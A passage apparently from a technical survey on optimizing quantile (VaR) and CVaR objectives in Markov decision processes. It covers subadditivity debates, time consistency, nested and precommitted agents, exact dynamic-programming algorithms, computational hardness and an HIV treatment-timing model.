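Not all coherent measures have this property. CVaR does, because by the formula given earlier it is a maximum over expressions that are linear in the distribution, so the CVaR of a mixture is never above the average of the two CVaRs. (It can be below both, as with the mountain road and the contract.) *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives a counterexample using a measure of costs that takes the larger of two numbers: the CVaR of the worst half, and a weighted average with 0.8 on the mean and 0.2 on the CVaR of the worst tenth. One action costs 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing;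 the other costs 1.4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Each scores 1.4, while a fair coin toss between them scores 1.2, which is better because these are costs. The first action has the higher weighted average and the second has the higher CVaR of the worst half, and the toss falls between them on both.

### Jumps

The mountain road's VaR dropped from 50 to 0 when ice became slightly more likely, and such a jump can be of any size. In the gamble from the start of this section, let the loss of 1,000,000 have a probability of 0.049 and then 0.051:

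| Criterion | Loss has probability 0.049 | Loss has probability 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −48,989 | −50,989 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −980,000 | −1,000,000 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 12 | −1,000,000 |

The mean changes by about 4% and CVaR by about 2%. The loss has no effect on VaR in the first case, but in the second, VaR is the same as if the loss were certain. A small change in α has the same effect. In the original gamble, where the loss has probability 0.04, VaR is 12 at α = 0.040 and −1,000,000 at α = 0.039. Acerbi and Tasche list continuity in α as an advantage of expected shortfall over VaR.

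The two columns are hard to tell apart when the probability has to be estimated from records. The standard error of an estimated probability near 0.05 is about $\sqrt{0.05\times 0.95/n}$ with n independent observations. Each probability is 0.001 from α, and n has to be about 190,000 for two standard errors to be that small. Learning algorithms face the same difficulty. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues consider the gap between α and the probability of falling short of the quantile, which here is 0.05 − 0.049 = 0.001. They prove that in some processes the losses of any learning algorithm must grow as the smallest such gap shrinks.

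### Should a risk measure be subadditive?

Artzner and colleagues defend subadditivity with the remark that "a merger does not create extra risk". Acerbi and Tasche go further and refuse to call VaR a risk measure. In their view, using it to measure risk is like measuring temperature with a barometer, and no sensible set of axioms could allow violations of subadditivity.

*Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) argues that subadditivity, the requirement that a combined risk never measure more than the sum of its parts, assumes what it should prove. Some risks may interact so that the combination is worse than its parts, and a good measure should show this. The paper also objects to the word "coherent" because it suggests that all other measures are incoherent. *On the Necessity of Five Risk Measures* (2011) gives the example of a traveller who must drink from three streams, any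 of which may be poisoned. Drinking from all three only adds to the danger. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* cites Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch as a merger that created risk.

These examples are weaker objections to subadditivity than they seem, because the axiom is about adding payoffs. If a third of the poison is as deadly as all of it, the result of drinking from three streams is not the average of the results of drinking from each one alone. Likewise, a merged bank need not earn the sum of what the two banks would have earned separately. A subadditive measure can assign such a combination a higher risk if we apply it to the combination's actual payoff.

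Extremely fat tails are a better argument against the subadditivity axiom. When the tail index is below 1, spreading money over independent positions makes large losses more likely, so VaR should rise. But such returns have no finite mean, and bounded returns cannot have tails this fat.

If regulators use a measure that isn't subadditive, a bank can reduce its required capital by breaking up into subsidiaries. Defenders of subadditivity regard this as a loophole. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* argues that a break-up may be healthy, since one unit's loss then can't bankrupt the others, and that a subadditive measure rewards banks for merging until they are too big to fail. It concludes that arguments about incentives can't settle by themselves whether a risk measure should be subadditive.

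Föllmer and Weber also criticize coherence, but from the other side. They reject positive homogeneity, under which an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size. They prefer convex measures, which still reward diversification but allow risk to grow faster than the stake. VaR does neither, because it is positively homogeneous and not convex.

Daníelsson and colleagues conclude that for most practical purposes nobody needs to replace VaR "solely for reasons of coherence". Their evidence supports this conclusion for ordinary share portfolios, but much less for loans. It does not apply to the agent who turned down a sure 10, because that choice involved a single gamble and nothing to diversify.

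## Why does the right quantile level change as events unfold?

An agent with α = 0.10 faces a fair coin toss. Heads leads to state B, where the agent collects 20 and makes no decision. Tails leads to state G, where the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.85 and loses 100 with probability 0.15.

Before the toss, a plan to gamble in G loses 100 with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. This is within the 0.10 that the agent may disregard, so the plan's VaR is 12. A plan to take the sure 10 has a VaR of only 10, because half of all runs end with that payoff, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the coin lands tails and the agent applies the same objective to what remains, the loss has probability 0.15. The gamble's VaR is now −100, so the agent prefers the sure 10, even though the original plan already took the possibility of tails into account.

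### Time consistency

A criterion that never produces this kind of reversal is time-consistent. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) uses a standard definition, which compares two plans that pay the same up to some later date. If one is at least as good as the other from that date on, in every state the process may have reached, it must also be at least as good at the start. On the coin tree, the two plans are identical in B and the sure 10 is better in G, yet the plan to gamble is better at the start. *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009) showed that VaR fails this requirement and discussed examples where the failure leads to inconsistent behaviour.

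The mean is time-consistent because averaging the conditional means gives the overall mean. Taking the quantile of the conditional quantiles does not, in general, give the overall quantile. Under the plan to gamble, for example, VaR is 20 in B and −100 in G. The VaR of an even chance of 20 or −100 is −100, but the VaR of the return is 12.

A reversal can leave the agent worse off however the coin lands. Suppose the agent intends to take the sure 10, and before the toss a trader offers to replace it with the gamble for a fee of 1. The agent accepts because the trade raises its VaR from 10 to 11, even after the fee. If the coin lands tails, the trader offers to swap back for another 1, and the agent accepts because a sure 8 is better than a VaR of −101. It ends with 8 instead of 10 after tails, and with 19 instead of 20 after heads.

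Once the agent has paid the first fee, it regrets the trade in both states. Economists call a series of trades like this a money pump. It works only on an agent that doesn't foresee its own change of mind. *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) gives a similar example, for levels between 0.5 and 0.75, in which the preference also reverses in every state.

### How the level moves

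The agent can carry out its original plan and still choose by a quantile in G if it uses a different level there. Runs through B always pay 20, so the agent can apply the whole 0.10 that it may disregard to runs through G. Only half of all runs reach G, so the level there is 0.10/0.5 = 0.20. At that level the gamble's VaR is 12, and the agent gambles as planned.

If the next state is i with probability $p_i$, and the agent uses level $q_i$ there, the levels have to satisfy

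$$\sum_i p_i q_i\le\alpha .$$

Li and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the current quantile level, which a dynamic program updates after every step. An agent that maximises the median starts at a level of 0.5. If early rewards are high, the level drops below 0.5 and the agent plays more cautiously, while if they are low, the level rises and the agent takes more risk.

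They also use the moving level to answer the charge of inconsistency. In their view, a quantile objective specifies a family of criteria, one for each level, so comparing two plans at a single level after the first step isn't enough. They prove that if one plan is at least as good as another at every level after every possible first step, it is also at least as good at the start. The coin tree doesn't meet this condition, because in G the sure 10 is better at levels below 0.15 and the gamble is better at 0.15 and above.

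The theorem is true, but it is a weak test because any criterion that respects dominance would pass it. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good at every quantile level. If it dominates after every first step, averaging over the first steps shows that it also dominates at the start. The more useful part of the reply is that the agent should change its quantile level.

A drawback of a moving level is that the choice in G can depend on what would have happened in B, much as the haulier's choice of road depended on the strike. Suppose B now pays 20 with probability 0.85 and loses 50 with probability 0.15. If the plan is to take the sure 10 in G, losses in B use up 0.075 of the allowance. The remaining 0.025 gives a level of 0.05 in G, which is too low for the gamble. The best plan is now to take the sure 10, which gives a VaR of 10, compared with −50 for gambling. The options in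 G have not changed, so no ranking of them that ignores B can agree with the initial ranking in both versions of the tree. *Time consistency of nonconvex risk measures* investigates whether weaker definitions of consistency are easier to satisfy. Even under these, a measure has at most one consistent update, and it may have none.

The level can rise to 1. At α = 0.10, ice on the mountain road accounts for the haulier's whole allowance for bad outcomes, so once the truck is on ice, the objective puts no limit on how badly the run may end. CVaR also needs a level that changes, but CVaR at level 1 is the mean. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which the level rises from 0.1 to 1.0 in a single step.

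The same thing happens to a haulier who maximises CVaR at α = 0.10. Suppose a driver who meets ice can turn back, for a total return of −45. At the depot, the mountain road has a CVaR of −40 if the plan is to drive on over ice and −45 if the plan is to turn back, so the haulier plans to drive on. But if the haulier applies CVaR at 0.10 again once the truck is on ice, driving on has a CVaR of −100, so turning back is better.

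### Three agents on the coin tree

*Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* starts from the principle that later stages should not change a policy designed at the first stage. The paper calls this principle vague because it does not specify which criterion applies at the later stages. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) distinguishes three options for CVaR, and VaR has the same three.

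A precommitted agent maximises VaR once, at the start, and follows that plan with a moving level. A re-planning agent applies VaR at 0.10 afresh in every state to the return still to come. A nested agent works backwards from the end with

$$v_t(s)=\max_a \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[r_t+v_{t+1}(s')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. In G it compares 10 with −100, so $v(G)=10$. In B the value is 20. At the start it takes the VaR of an even chance of 20 and 10, which is 10.

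The re-planning agent and the nested agent both take the sure 10 in G, but only the nested agent expects to. The difference matters if the agent can take a sure 11 instead of the coin toss:

| Agent | Value it gives the toss | Choice in G | Actual VaR of the toss | Choice when offered 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 12 | gamble | 12 | toss |
| Re-planning | 12 | sure 10 | 10 | toss |
| Nested | 10 | sure 10 | 10 | sure 11 |

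The re-planning agent turns down 11 because it expects a VaR of 12, but it ends up with 10, the worst result by its own criterion.

The precommitted agent gets the highest VaR, but it needs a way to hold itself to the plan. In G it has to choose a gamble with a mean of −4.8 over a sure 10. As with the strike, this is reasonable only if the objective represents a promise. An agent that has promised at least 12 in 90% of runs gets at least 12 in 92.5% of them if it gambles in G, but in only half if it takes the sure 10. Haskell and colleagues report an argument for precommitment, which is that objectives for the final outcome are easier to specify and interpret, and closer to what people mean by an acceptable result.

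An agent that can't commit to a plan may still predict its later choices. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (2016) describes this as consistent planning, in which the agent treats its later selves as other players in a game and makes the best choice given what they will choose. On the coin tree, such an agent expects to take the sure 10, so it values the toss at 10 and accepts the 11, as the nested agent does.

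The consistent planner and the nested agent differ in how they value risks they can't influence. If the gamble is the only option in G, the consistent planner values the toss at its true VaR of 12, but the nested agent values it at −100. The same paper objects that consistent planning doesn't really solve the original problem, because the value of the game is usually different from that of the original problem (here 10 instead of 12). The objection applies equally to the nested agent, unless one regards the nested objective as the right one.

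### Recursive quantile preferences

Several economists do regard it that way. De Castro and Galvao point out that simply replacing the expectation of discounted utility with a quantile produces inconsistent preferences. They instead replace the expectation in the recursive equation. The value of a consumption plan is then

$$V_t=u(c_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[V_{t+1}],$$

where $u(c_t)$ is the utility of consumption at time t and the agent takes the quantile given what it knows at that time. (They use the lower quantile, which gives the same results on the coin tree.) They prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent, and add that nobody can therefore run a money pump against an agent who holds them.

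Besides consistency, de Castro and Galvao favor recursive quantiles because they separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to move consumption from one date to another. With expected utility, the curvature of the utility function u determines both. With a recursive quantile, u determines only the willingness to shift consumption, because applying an increasing function to the payoffs doesn't change which lottery has the higher quantile. Attitude to risk depends only on the quantile level α. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* counts this as a simplification, since describing attitude to risk usually takes a whole function rather than one number. A popular model by Epstein and Zin also separates the two attitudes, but de Castro and Galvao object that an agent with those preferences may accept lower lifetime utility in every state just to reduce risk.

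Adding up utilities over time seems at odds with the ordinal argument for quantiles, which needs only a ranking of complete runs. De Castro and Galvao reply that the addition follows from a set of axioms. The central one is that a plan must be at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible history. But the agent still needs numerical utilities to compare dates, so the objective loses part of the appeal of a purely ordinal one.

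The practical advantage is that standard dynamic programming works. Suppose two guesses of the value function differ by at most d in any state. Their VaRs then also differ by at most d, and discounting by γ reduces the difference to at most γd. Repeating the calculation therefore leads from any bounded guess to the same value function. In *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, de Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025) prove this for more general problems, including some where random shocks affect the next state, and apply the method to saving and job search.

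The hard part of their proof is proving continuity, because a quantile can jump. In one of their examples, the median of the next shock is 1/2 whenever the current shock is positive but 1/4 when it is zero. Their conditions on the shocks exclude such cases. They also cite an experiment in which quantile preferences described between 30% and 50% of participants better than expected utility did. This is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't settle how an agent ought to choose.

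Operations researchers arrived at similar objectives for computational reasons. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) apply a risk measure at each step and show that, under suitable conditions, some Markov policy is optimal, so the agent needs no augmented state. With an infinite horizon, it can use the same rule at every step. Their main infinite-horizon result requires a coherent risk measure, which rules out VaR, but a weaker condition suffices for problems where a higher state is always better and costs have a lower bound. VaR meets this condition because, when two positions always rise and fall together, the VaR of their sum is the sum of their VaRs.

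If the risk measure is coherent, the nested value is the worst expected return when an adversary may change the transition probabilities, within limits, at every step. With nested CVaR, the adversary may multiply each probability by up to 1/α. Cheridito and Stadje proposed both nested VaR and nested CVaR as time-consistent replacements for VaR, but only nested CVaR is coherent.

### What the level means after nesting

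In a nested objective, α no longer refers to a quantile of the return. If the agent in the coin example commits to gambling and learns the results of the coin and the gamble together, there is only one step and the nested value is 12. If it learns the result of the coin first, the value is −100, even though the payoffs and their probabilities are the same. De Castro and Galvao accept this dependence on timing because attitudes to risk and to timing can be separate only if it matters when uncertainty resolves. For someone who cares about the final return, the dependence is a serious defect. More generally, *Risk averse stochastic programming* finds that time consistency conflicts with several desirable properties of risk measures.

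The effect can grow with the number of steps. Suppose each step depends on one random shock, and a higher shock is always better for both the immediate reward and everything after it. Because increasing functions preserve quantiles, the nested agent plans as if every shock were certain to equal its own α-quantile. With α = 0.10 and ten independent shocks with continuous distributions, it plans for ten results at the 10% point, although the chance of all ten being that bad or worse is one in ten billion. Bäuerle and Glauner found that the optimal policy in a monotone model with recursive VaR is myopic, meaning it optimizes only for the current step.

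Haskell and colleagues report that nested measures have been criticized as hard to elicit and interpret, and that they can be too conservative. Nested VaR can also be not conservative enough, because a loss rare enough to ignore at each step may be likely over many steps.

Li and colleagues compared nested and static policies in a simulation. A player on a chain of states either stays or moves at random to a neighbouring state, and collects a reward that depends on the state. For three randomly generated versions of the game, they computed the best achievable value of every quantile. They then solved the nested problem at several levels, using an objective from Jiang and Powell (2018), and simulated the resulting policies to find the distribution of the total reward.

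At every quantile, the static optimum was above what the nested policies achieved. Apart from simulation error, this had to be true, because no policy can have a higher quantile than the policy that maximises it. The nested policy for level 0.2 was among the most cautious and matched the best achievable result at the very bottom of the distribution, while other levels gave policies that did better at high quantiles. So a nested objective can find sensible cautious policies with less computation, but Li and colleagues note that its level is often arbitrary and hard to choose in advance. Someone who wants a good 10% quantile of the total reward has to try several levels and simulate the results, rather than simply setting the level to 0.10.

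## How is a quantile-optimal policy computed when the environment is known?

On the coin tree, the agent can find the best plan by comparing two options in G. Most processes have far too many plans to compare them all. With ten states, there can be 100,000 different histories after five steps. A quantile-optimal policy may depend on the history, so an agent with two actions has 2^100,000 possible rules for that step alone.

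Dynamic programming avoids listing every plan by working backwards from the last step and storing one value for each state. The state alone isn't enough for a quantile, so two exact methods each add one number to it. One method adds the amount the agent still has to collect, and the other adds the quantile level that applies from that step on.

### From a quantile to a target

A policy's VaR is at least y exactly when its return reaches y with probability at least 1 − α. Some policy therefore has a VaR of at least y exactly when the highest achievable probability of reaching y is at least 1 − α. This gives the identity

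$$\max_{\pi}\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R^{\pi})=\max\Big\{y:\ \max_{\pi}P(R^{\pi}\ge y)\ge 1-\alpha\Big\},$$

which Gilbert and colleagues use as the basis of their algorithm. For a fixed y, the inner maximisation is a target-probability problem. It is much easier than the original problem, because a probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 or 0. The agent can ignore the ordinary rewards, count 1 at the end of the run if the total has reached y and 0 otherwise, and maximise the average.

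Whether the run ends with 1 or 0 depends on everything collected along the way, so the augmented state consists of the ordinary state s and the amount w still needed. Let $W_t(s,w)$ be the highest probability of collecting at least w from time t onwards. At the end, $W_T(s,w)$ is 1 if w is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there,

$$W_t(s,w)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s',\,w-r),$$

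where r is the reward for that step. (With discounting, the new amount is (w − r)/γ, because later rewards count for less.)

On the coin tree, where the gamble in G pays 12 with probability 0.85, the probabilities of reaching each target are:

| Target y | Sure 10 in G | Gamble in G | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.925 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At α = 0.10 the best probability has to be at least 0.9, and the highest target that meets this is 12. The same table gives a best VaR of 10 for α below 0.075, 12 from 0.075 up to 0.5, and 20 from 0.5 upwards.

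The agent always arrives in G with nothing collected, so the amount still needed adds no information there. It does add information for a courier who makes two deliveries. The first pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. For the second, the courier can choose a job that pays 10 for certain or one that pays 20 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. To reach a total of 20, the courier should take the certain job after earning 10 and the risky job after earning 0. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so VaR at α = 0.10 is 20. A courier who ignores the first payment reaches 20 with probability 0.5 by always taking the certain job and 0.8 by always taking the risky one, so VaR is only 10 in both cases.

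Researchers used this kind of augmented state long before applying it to quantiles of the return. Xia and Pan credit the idea of tracking the remaining goal to White, who used it in 1993 for a probability criterion. Hau and colleagues list a 1999 paper by Wu and Lin among those that add the accumulated reward to the state.

Early work on quantiles themselves addressed a narrower problem. In *Percentile Performance Criteria for Limiting Average Markov Decision Processes* (1995), Filar, Krass and Ross maximised a quantile of the average reward per step over an infinite run. Xia and Pan point out that if the process can get from any state to any other, this average tends to be the same in every run, because good and bad luck cancel out. The quantile then equals the mean. The choice between them matters only when the process can end up in one of several groups of states that it never leaves,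 and the 1995 method works by splitting the process into such groups. The paper left discounted returns as an open problem.

### Choosing which targets to try

Gilbert and colleagues search for the best target by repeated halving. They begin with the lowest and highest possible returns and solve the target-probability problem for the midpoint. If the best probability is at least 1 − α, they continue in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. When possible returns span 1,000,000, finding the best VaR to within 1 takes 20 rounds.

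Xia and Pan instead set each target to the VaR of the current policy. They describe the task as a bilevel problem, with a search over policies inside a search over targets. Because they use the lower quantile, the inner search finds the policy with the smallest probability of ending at or below the target. If this probability is less than α, the new policy has a strictly higher VaR, and the procedure repeats. Otherwise, no policy has a higher VaR than the current one.

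Suppose the agent on the coin tree starts with the plan to take the sure 10, whose lower quantile at α = 0.10 is 10. The plan to gamble ends at or below 10 with probability 0.075, which is less than 0.10, so it replaces the first plan. Its lower quantile is 12. Both plans end at or below 12 with probability 0.5, which is more than 0.10, so the procedure stops. It stops after finitely many rounds because each replacement improves the VaR and a finite process has only finitely many deterministic policies.

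Minimising the probability of ending at or below the best lower quantile can select a policy that does not achieve that quantile. At α = 0.10 the haulier's best lower quantile is 40, on the motorway. But the probability of ending at or below 40 is 1 on the motorway and 0.10 on the mountain road, so minimising it selects the mountain road, whose lower quantile is 0. Gilbert and colleagues, and Xia and Pan, therefore use the next possible return below the best value as the target. In this example the target is 0, which selects the motorway because it never gives a return of 0 or less. With the upper quantile, the best value itself works as the target.

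The policy-improvement method can also optimise a quantile of the long-run distribution of single-step rewards. This objective does not depend on accumulated reward, so no augmented state is necessary. The agent minimises the long-run fraction of steps whose reward is at or below the target. For a random process with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, Xia and Pan found the best policy in 1,349 seconds. They estimated that trying every possible target would have taken about 103 days.

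Xia and Pan applied this version to a small electricity grid with renewable generation and a battery. The reward is the power sold to the main grid, and it is negative when the small grid buys power. The best quantile was −1.6 at α = 0.1, −0.6 at α = 0.5 and 0.6 at α = 0.9. The first figure means that the power deficit is 1.6 or more in the worst 10% of cases, though they interpret it as a deficit of 1.6 in those cases.

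### Dividing the allowance among the next states

The other exact method keeps the quantile level in the state, as the previous section described. At each step, the agent chooses how to divide the allowance for bad outcomes among the possible next states.

Suppose an action leads to state $s_i$ with probability $p_i$ and pays $r_i$ on the way. If the agent accepts a probability $q_i$ of missing the target after reaching $s_i$, its overall probability of missing is at most $\sum_i p_iq_i$, which must not exceed α. From $s_i$, the highest total it can reach on these terms is $r_i+v_{t+1}(s_i,q_i)$, where $v_{t+1}$ is the best VaR from the next step onwards. The target has to be within reach in every next state, so the smallest of these totals determines the value. This gives the recursion

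$$v_t(s,\alpha)=\max_a\ \max_{q}\ \min_{i:\,q_i<1}\big[r_i+v_{t+1}(s_i,q_i)\big],\qquad \sum_i p_iq_i\le\alpha .$$

The minimum excludes any state with $q_i=1$. The agent accepts missing the target whenever it reaches such a state, so the state does not limit the target.

On the coin tree at α = 0.10, each branch has probability 0.5, so the two levels can add up to at most 0.20. State B is worth 20 at any level below 1. At levels below 0.15, the agent in G takes the sure payoff, so G is worth 10. At 0.15 and above, it gambles and G is worth 12. If the agent gives 0.20 to G and 0 to B, the smaller of the two values is 12. To do better, it would have to leave out G, which would require an allowance of 0.5, more than the 0.10 available.

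Li and colleagues find the best division with a greedy algorithm. It begins with level 0 everywhere and repeatedly raises the level of whichever next state has the lowest value, just far enough for that value to improve. Raising any other level would be a waste, since the lowest value determines the result. The algorithm runs as follows on the coin tree:

| Level in G | Level in B | Allowance used | Value |
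|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |

An α of 0.10 is enough for the second row but not the third, so the value is 12. The remaining 0.025 can also go to G, which raises G's level to 0.20, but the agent gambles there either way.

For each action, a single run of the greedy algorithm gives the value at every level α, as a step function that rises with α. The recursion requires all these values because the previous step may assign any level to the current state. The best value at each α is the maximum over actions. When following the policy, the agent takes the best action for its current state and level, observes the next state, and adopts the level that the calculation assigned to that state.

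The thresholds 0.075 and 0.5 also appear in the table of targets because the two methods compute inverse functions. The target method records the smallest probability of missing each amount, while the level method records the largest amount for each probability of missing. Xia and Pan consider the level method less intuitive because it depends on a sophisticated decomposition, but the underlying calculation is the same. The courier could remember either the amount still needed or the level. After earning nothing, the courier still needs 20 and has a level of 0.2, while after earning 10 the courier needs another 10 and has a level of 0.

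The recursion above is for the upper quantile. Li and colleagues' formula for the lower quantile needs the strict inequality that Hau and colleagues introduced in 2023, as the coin tree shows at α = 0.5. With the weak inequality, the agent can give G a level of 1 and leave it out, which yields an incorrect value of 20. The best lower median is 12, because half of all runs end at 12 or less under either plan. Li and colleagues' greedy algorithm, as originally written, still gives 12 because it assigns the endpoint 0.5 to the lower of the two steps.

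### Why the same division fails for CVaR

In the 2023 paper, Hau and colleagues prove that this decomposition is exact for VaR. They also show that similar decompositions for CVaR and a related measure can give the wrong policy, no matter how finely the calculation divides the range of levels. Several published algorithms for CVaR had relied on such a decomposition.

The CVaR version starts from a correct formula for a fixed policy. It uses the description of CVaR as the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by shifting probability towards bad outcomes. The adversary can do this in two stages, first choosing new probabilities $\zeta_i$ for the next states and then shifting probability within each one. This gives

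$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_i/p_i}(R\mid s_i),$$

where each $\alpha\zeta_i/p_i$ is at most 1. To find the best policy, one should maximise this minimum, so that the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. Chow, Tamar and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), instead placed the maximisation over actions inside the sum. That reverses the order, because the agent now picks its action in each state after the adversary has chosen ζ. The two orders give the same result only if the problem has a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its own.

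Hau and colleagues give an example without a saddle point. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 with probability 0.6. If the agent plans to take the sure 0, the worst half of the outcomes consists of zeros and CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst half consists of the loss, with probability 0.2, and 0.3 of the runs that pay 10, so

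$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5}=\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times 10}{0.5}=-14 .$$

The best CVaR is therefore 0. If the adversary moves first and puts probability ζ on state 1, taking the sure 0 is worth 10 − 10ζ. Gambling is worth 10 − 60ζ when ζ is at most 0.4, and 90ζ − 50 when it is larger. The sure 0 is worth least at ζ = 1, but the agent can then gamble, which is worth 40. Gambling is worth least at ζ = 0.4, but the agent can then take the sure 0, which is worth 6. The adversary does best at ζ = 0.6, where both options are worth 4. The decomposition therefore gives a value of 4, although no policy has a CVaR above 0.

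The decomposition can also lead to the wrong policy. At ζ = 0.6 it gives the two actions the same value, so an algorithm that uses it may choose the gamble, which has a CVaR of −14. A finer grid of levels doesn't help, because the calculation gives 4 even without rounding.

With VaR, dividing the allowance is also a maximisation, with no adversary involved, so the agent can choose the levels and the actions in either order and get the same result.

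For entropic value-at-risk, a 2022 decomposition by Ni and Lai fails even when the policy is fixed. This measure is also the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by changing the return distribution, but the limit is on the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the original. The adversary can use part of this allowance to change the probabilities of the next states and the rest to change the return distribution within each state. The decomposition assumes one particular split, whereas the true value depends on the split that is worst for the agent, so the formula can give too high a value. Hau and colleagues correct it for fixed policies, but the corrected version still fails when the agent has to choose a policy, as with CVaR.

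None of this affects methods that add the accumulated reward to the state. For CVaR, these methods use the formula from the first section that maximises over z and contains no minimisation. For each fixed z, an agent can solve an ordinary decision process with the accumulated reward in the state, and it can then search for the best z.

### How much computation it takes

If all rewards are whole numbers between −M and M, the total over T steps has only about 2MT possible values, so no staircase in the level method can have more than about that many steps. Li and colleagues conclude that with S states and A actions the whole calculation takes

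$$O\big(AST\cdot\max(MT,\,S)\big)$$

operations. For ten states, ten actions, 50 steps and rewards up to 100, this comes to about 25 million, which is not much for a computer. Maximising the mean takes about 50,000.

The bound is too low when an action can lead to many states, because the greedy algorithm must merge a separate staircase for each one. If all S states are possible, the staircases have up to about S × MT steps in total, which raises the figure in the example to about 250 million. Li and colleagues timed their algorithm on the chain game from the previous section, where it never merges more than two staircases. The running time grew with the square of the horizon and in proportion to the number of states, which matches the bound for such a process.

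Xia and Pan compared the two methods on random processes of about this size, with 12 processes for each setting. Average running times were similar, but those of their own method varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.2 compared with 59.7 for the level method, averaged over the horizons they tried. They conclude that their method is usually more efficient, but the results are better evidence that its running time is predictable than that it is faster. Their method also solves the problem for only one level and one starting state at a time, while the level method covers all levels and starting states in one pass.

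Both methods require a lot of computation when few runs share the same total. Suppose a process has two states and a single action, and a fair coin decides the state at every step. At step t, the agent collects an amount $a_t$ in one state and nothing in the other, so its return is the sum of a random subset of $a_1,\dots,a_T$. With 50 steps there are about 10^15 subsets, and if the amounts have many digits, nearly all the sums may be different. The mean is still half the sum of all the amounts, but checking whether the median is at most c requires determining whether at least half of the subsets add up to c or less.

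Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that this difficulty arises even in evaluating a fixed policy. In a process with two states and one action, where the agent has no decisions to make, deciding whether a quantile of the return is at most c is PP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PP, the class of problems that ask whether a majority of the possible random choices in a computation lead to the answer yes. PP contains NP. For one-off decisions, Xia and Pan cite a 2007 proof by Benati and Rizzi that optimising VaR is NP-hard.

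This doesn't contradict the bound for whole-number rewards, because that bound grows with the size of the largest reward, not with its number of digits. If a company keeps its accounts in cents instead of euros, M is 100 times larger, and so is the bound once MT exceeds S.

For practical use, Li and colleagues suggest either scaling up the rewards to keep more precision and then rounding them to whole numbers, or storing each value function only at evenly spaced levels, for example 10,000 of them. Rounding the rewards is safer because it bounds the error. If each reward changes by at most half a unit, the return over 50 steps changes by at most 25, and so does the VaR of every policy. A grid of levels gives no such guarantee, since a value function can jump between two grid points.

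Discounted processes with no last step need one further approximation. Li and colleagues show that the values converge when the recursion is repeated with every future value multiplied by γ. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps always add less than 1% of the largest possible return, so a fairly short calculation comes close. The resulting policy uses the same rule at every step, as long as the level remains part of the state. Gilbert and colleagues note that without the level, there may be no optimal policy that uses a single rule based on the current state.

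### When to start HIV treatment

Li and colleagues used the level method to work out when a patient with HIV should start antiretroviral therapy. In their model, early treatment protects the immune system but increases the risk of heart disease. Negoescu and colleagues (2012) had looked for the starting time with the highest expected number of quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Li and colleagues used the same kind of model but maximised a quantile instead of the expected value.

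The model covers women in the United States aged 20 to 90. A patient's state consists of her age, her time on treatment and her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength that the model divides into seven ranges. Every six months, she either waits or starts treatment, which then continues for life. The reward for each period is her quality-adjusted time alive, and a final reward represents her expected remaining life after age 90.

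At quantile levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, older patients and patients with high CD4 counts tended to wait, as they did when the objective was the mean. Older patients already have a higher risk of heart disease, and patients with high counts gain less from treatment. At higher quantile levels, patients started treatment sooner. For example, at age 60 and a CD4 count of 200, the risk-averse patient waits and the less risk-averse patient starts, because treatment is the riskier option in this model. It adds a chance of heart disease to the benefit for the immune system.

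Li and colleagues also tested how much a quantile objective can gain over the mean. They simulated 50,000 lives of a 20-year-old patient under the policy that maximises the mean, and compared each quantile of the result with the best achievable value at that level. The gap was larger at high quantiles, so they recommend the quantile method for patients who are less risk-averse. It also means that a cautious patient, the kind they use to motivate the method, has less to gain from it in this case. (No single policy achieves the best value at every level, so the comparison shows what each patient could gain from a policy designed for her own level.)

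The recommended actions were unstable near the boundary between waiting and starting. Li and colleagues suggest that the structure of the rewards or the transition probabilities may be responsible, and leave finding conditions that would rule this out to further research. A doctor would also have to track the level, because it changes depending on how the patient's health develops. A woman who starts at 20 with a level of 0.2 generally won't still have that level at 60. The study's advice comes from a calculation, not a clinical trial, so it depends on the accuracy of the estimated benefits and cardiac risk.

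### Quantiles over uncertain models

All these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study a problem with a similar name in which they are not. The agent has a probability distribution over possible models of the process, perhaps based on limited data. Each model gives a policy a certain mean return, and the agent maximises a quantile of these means:

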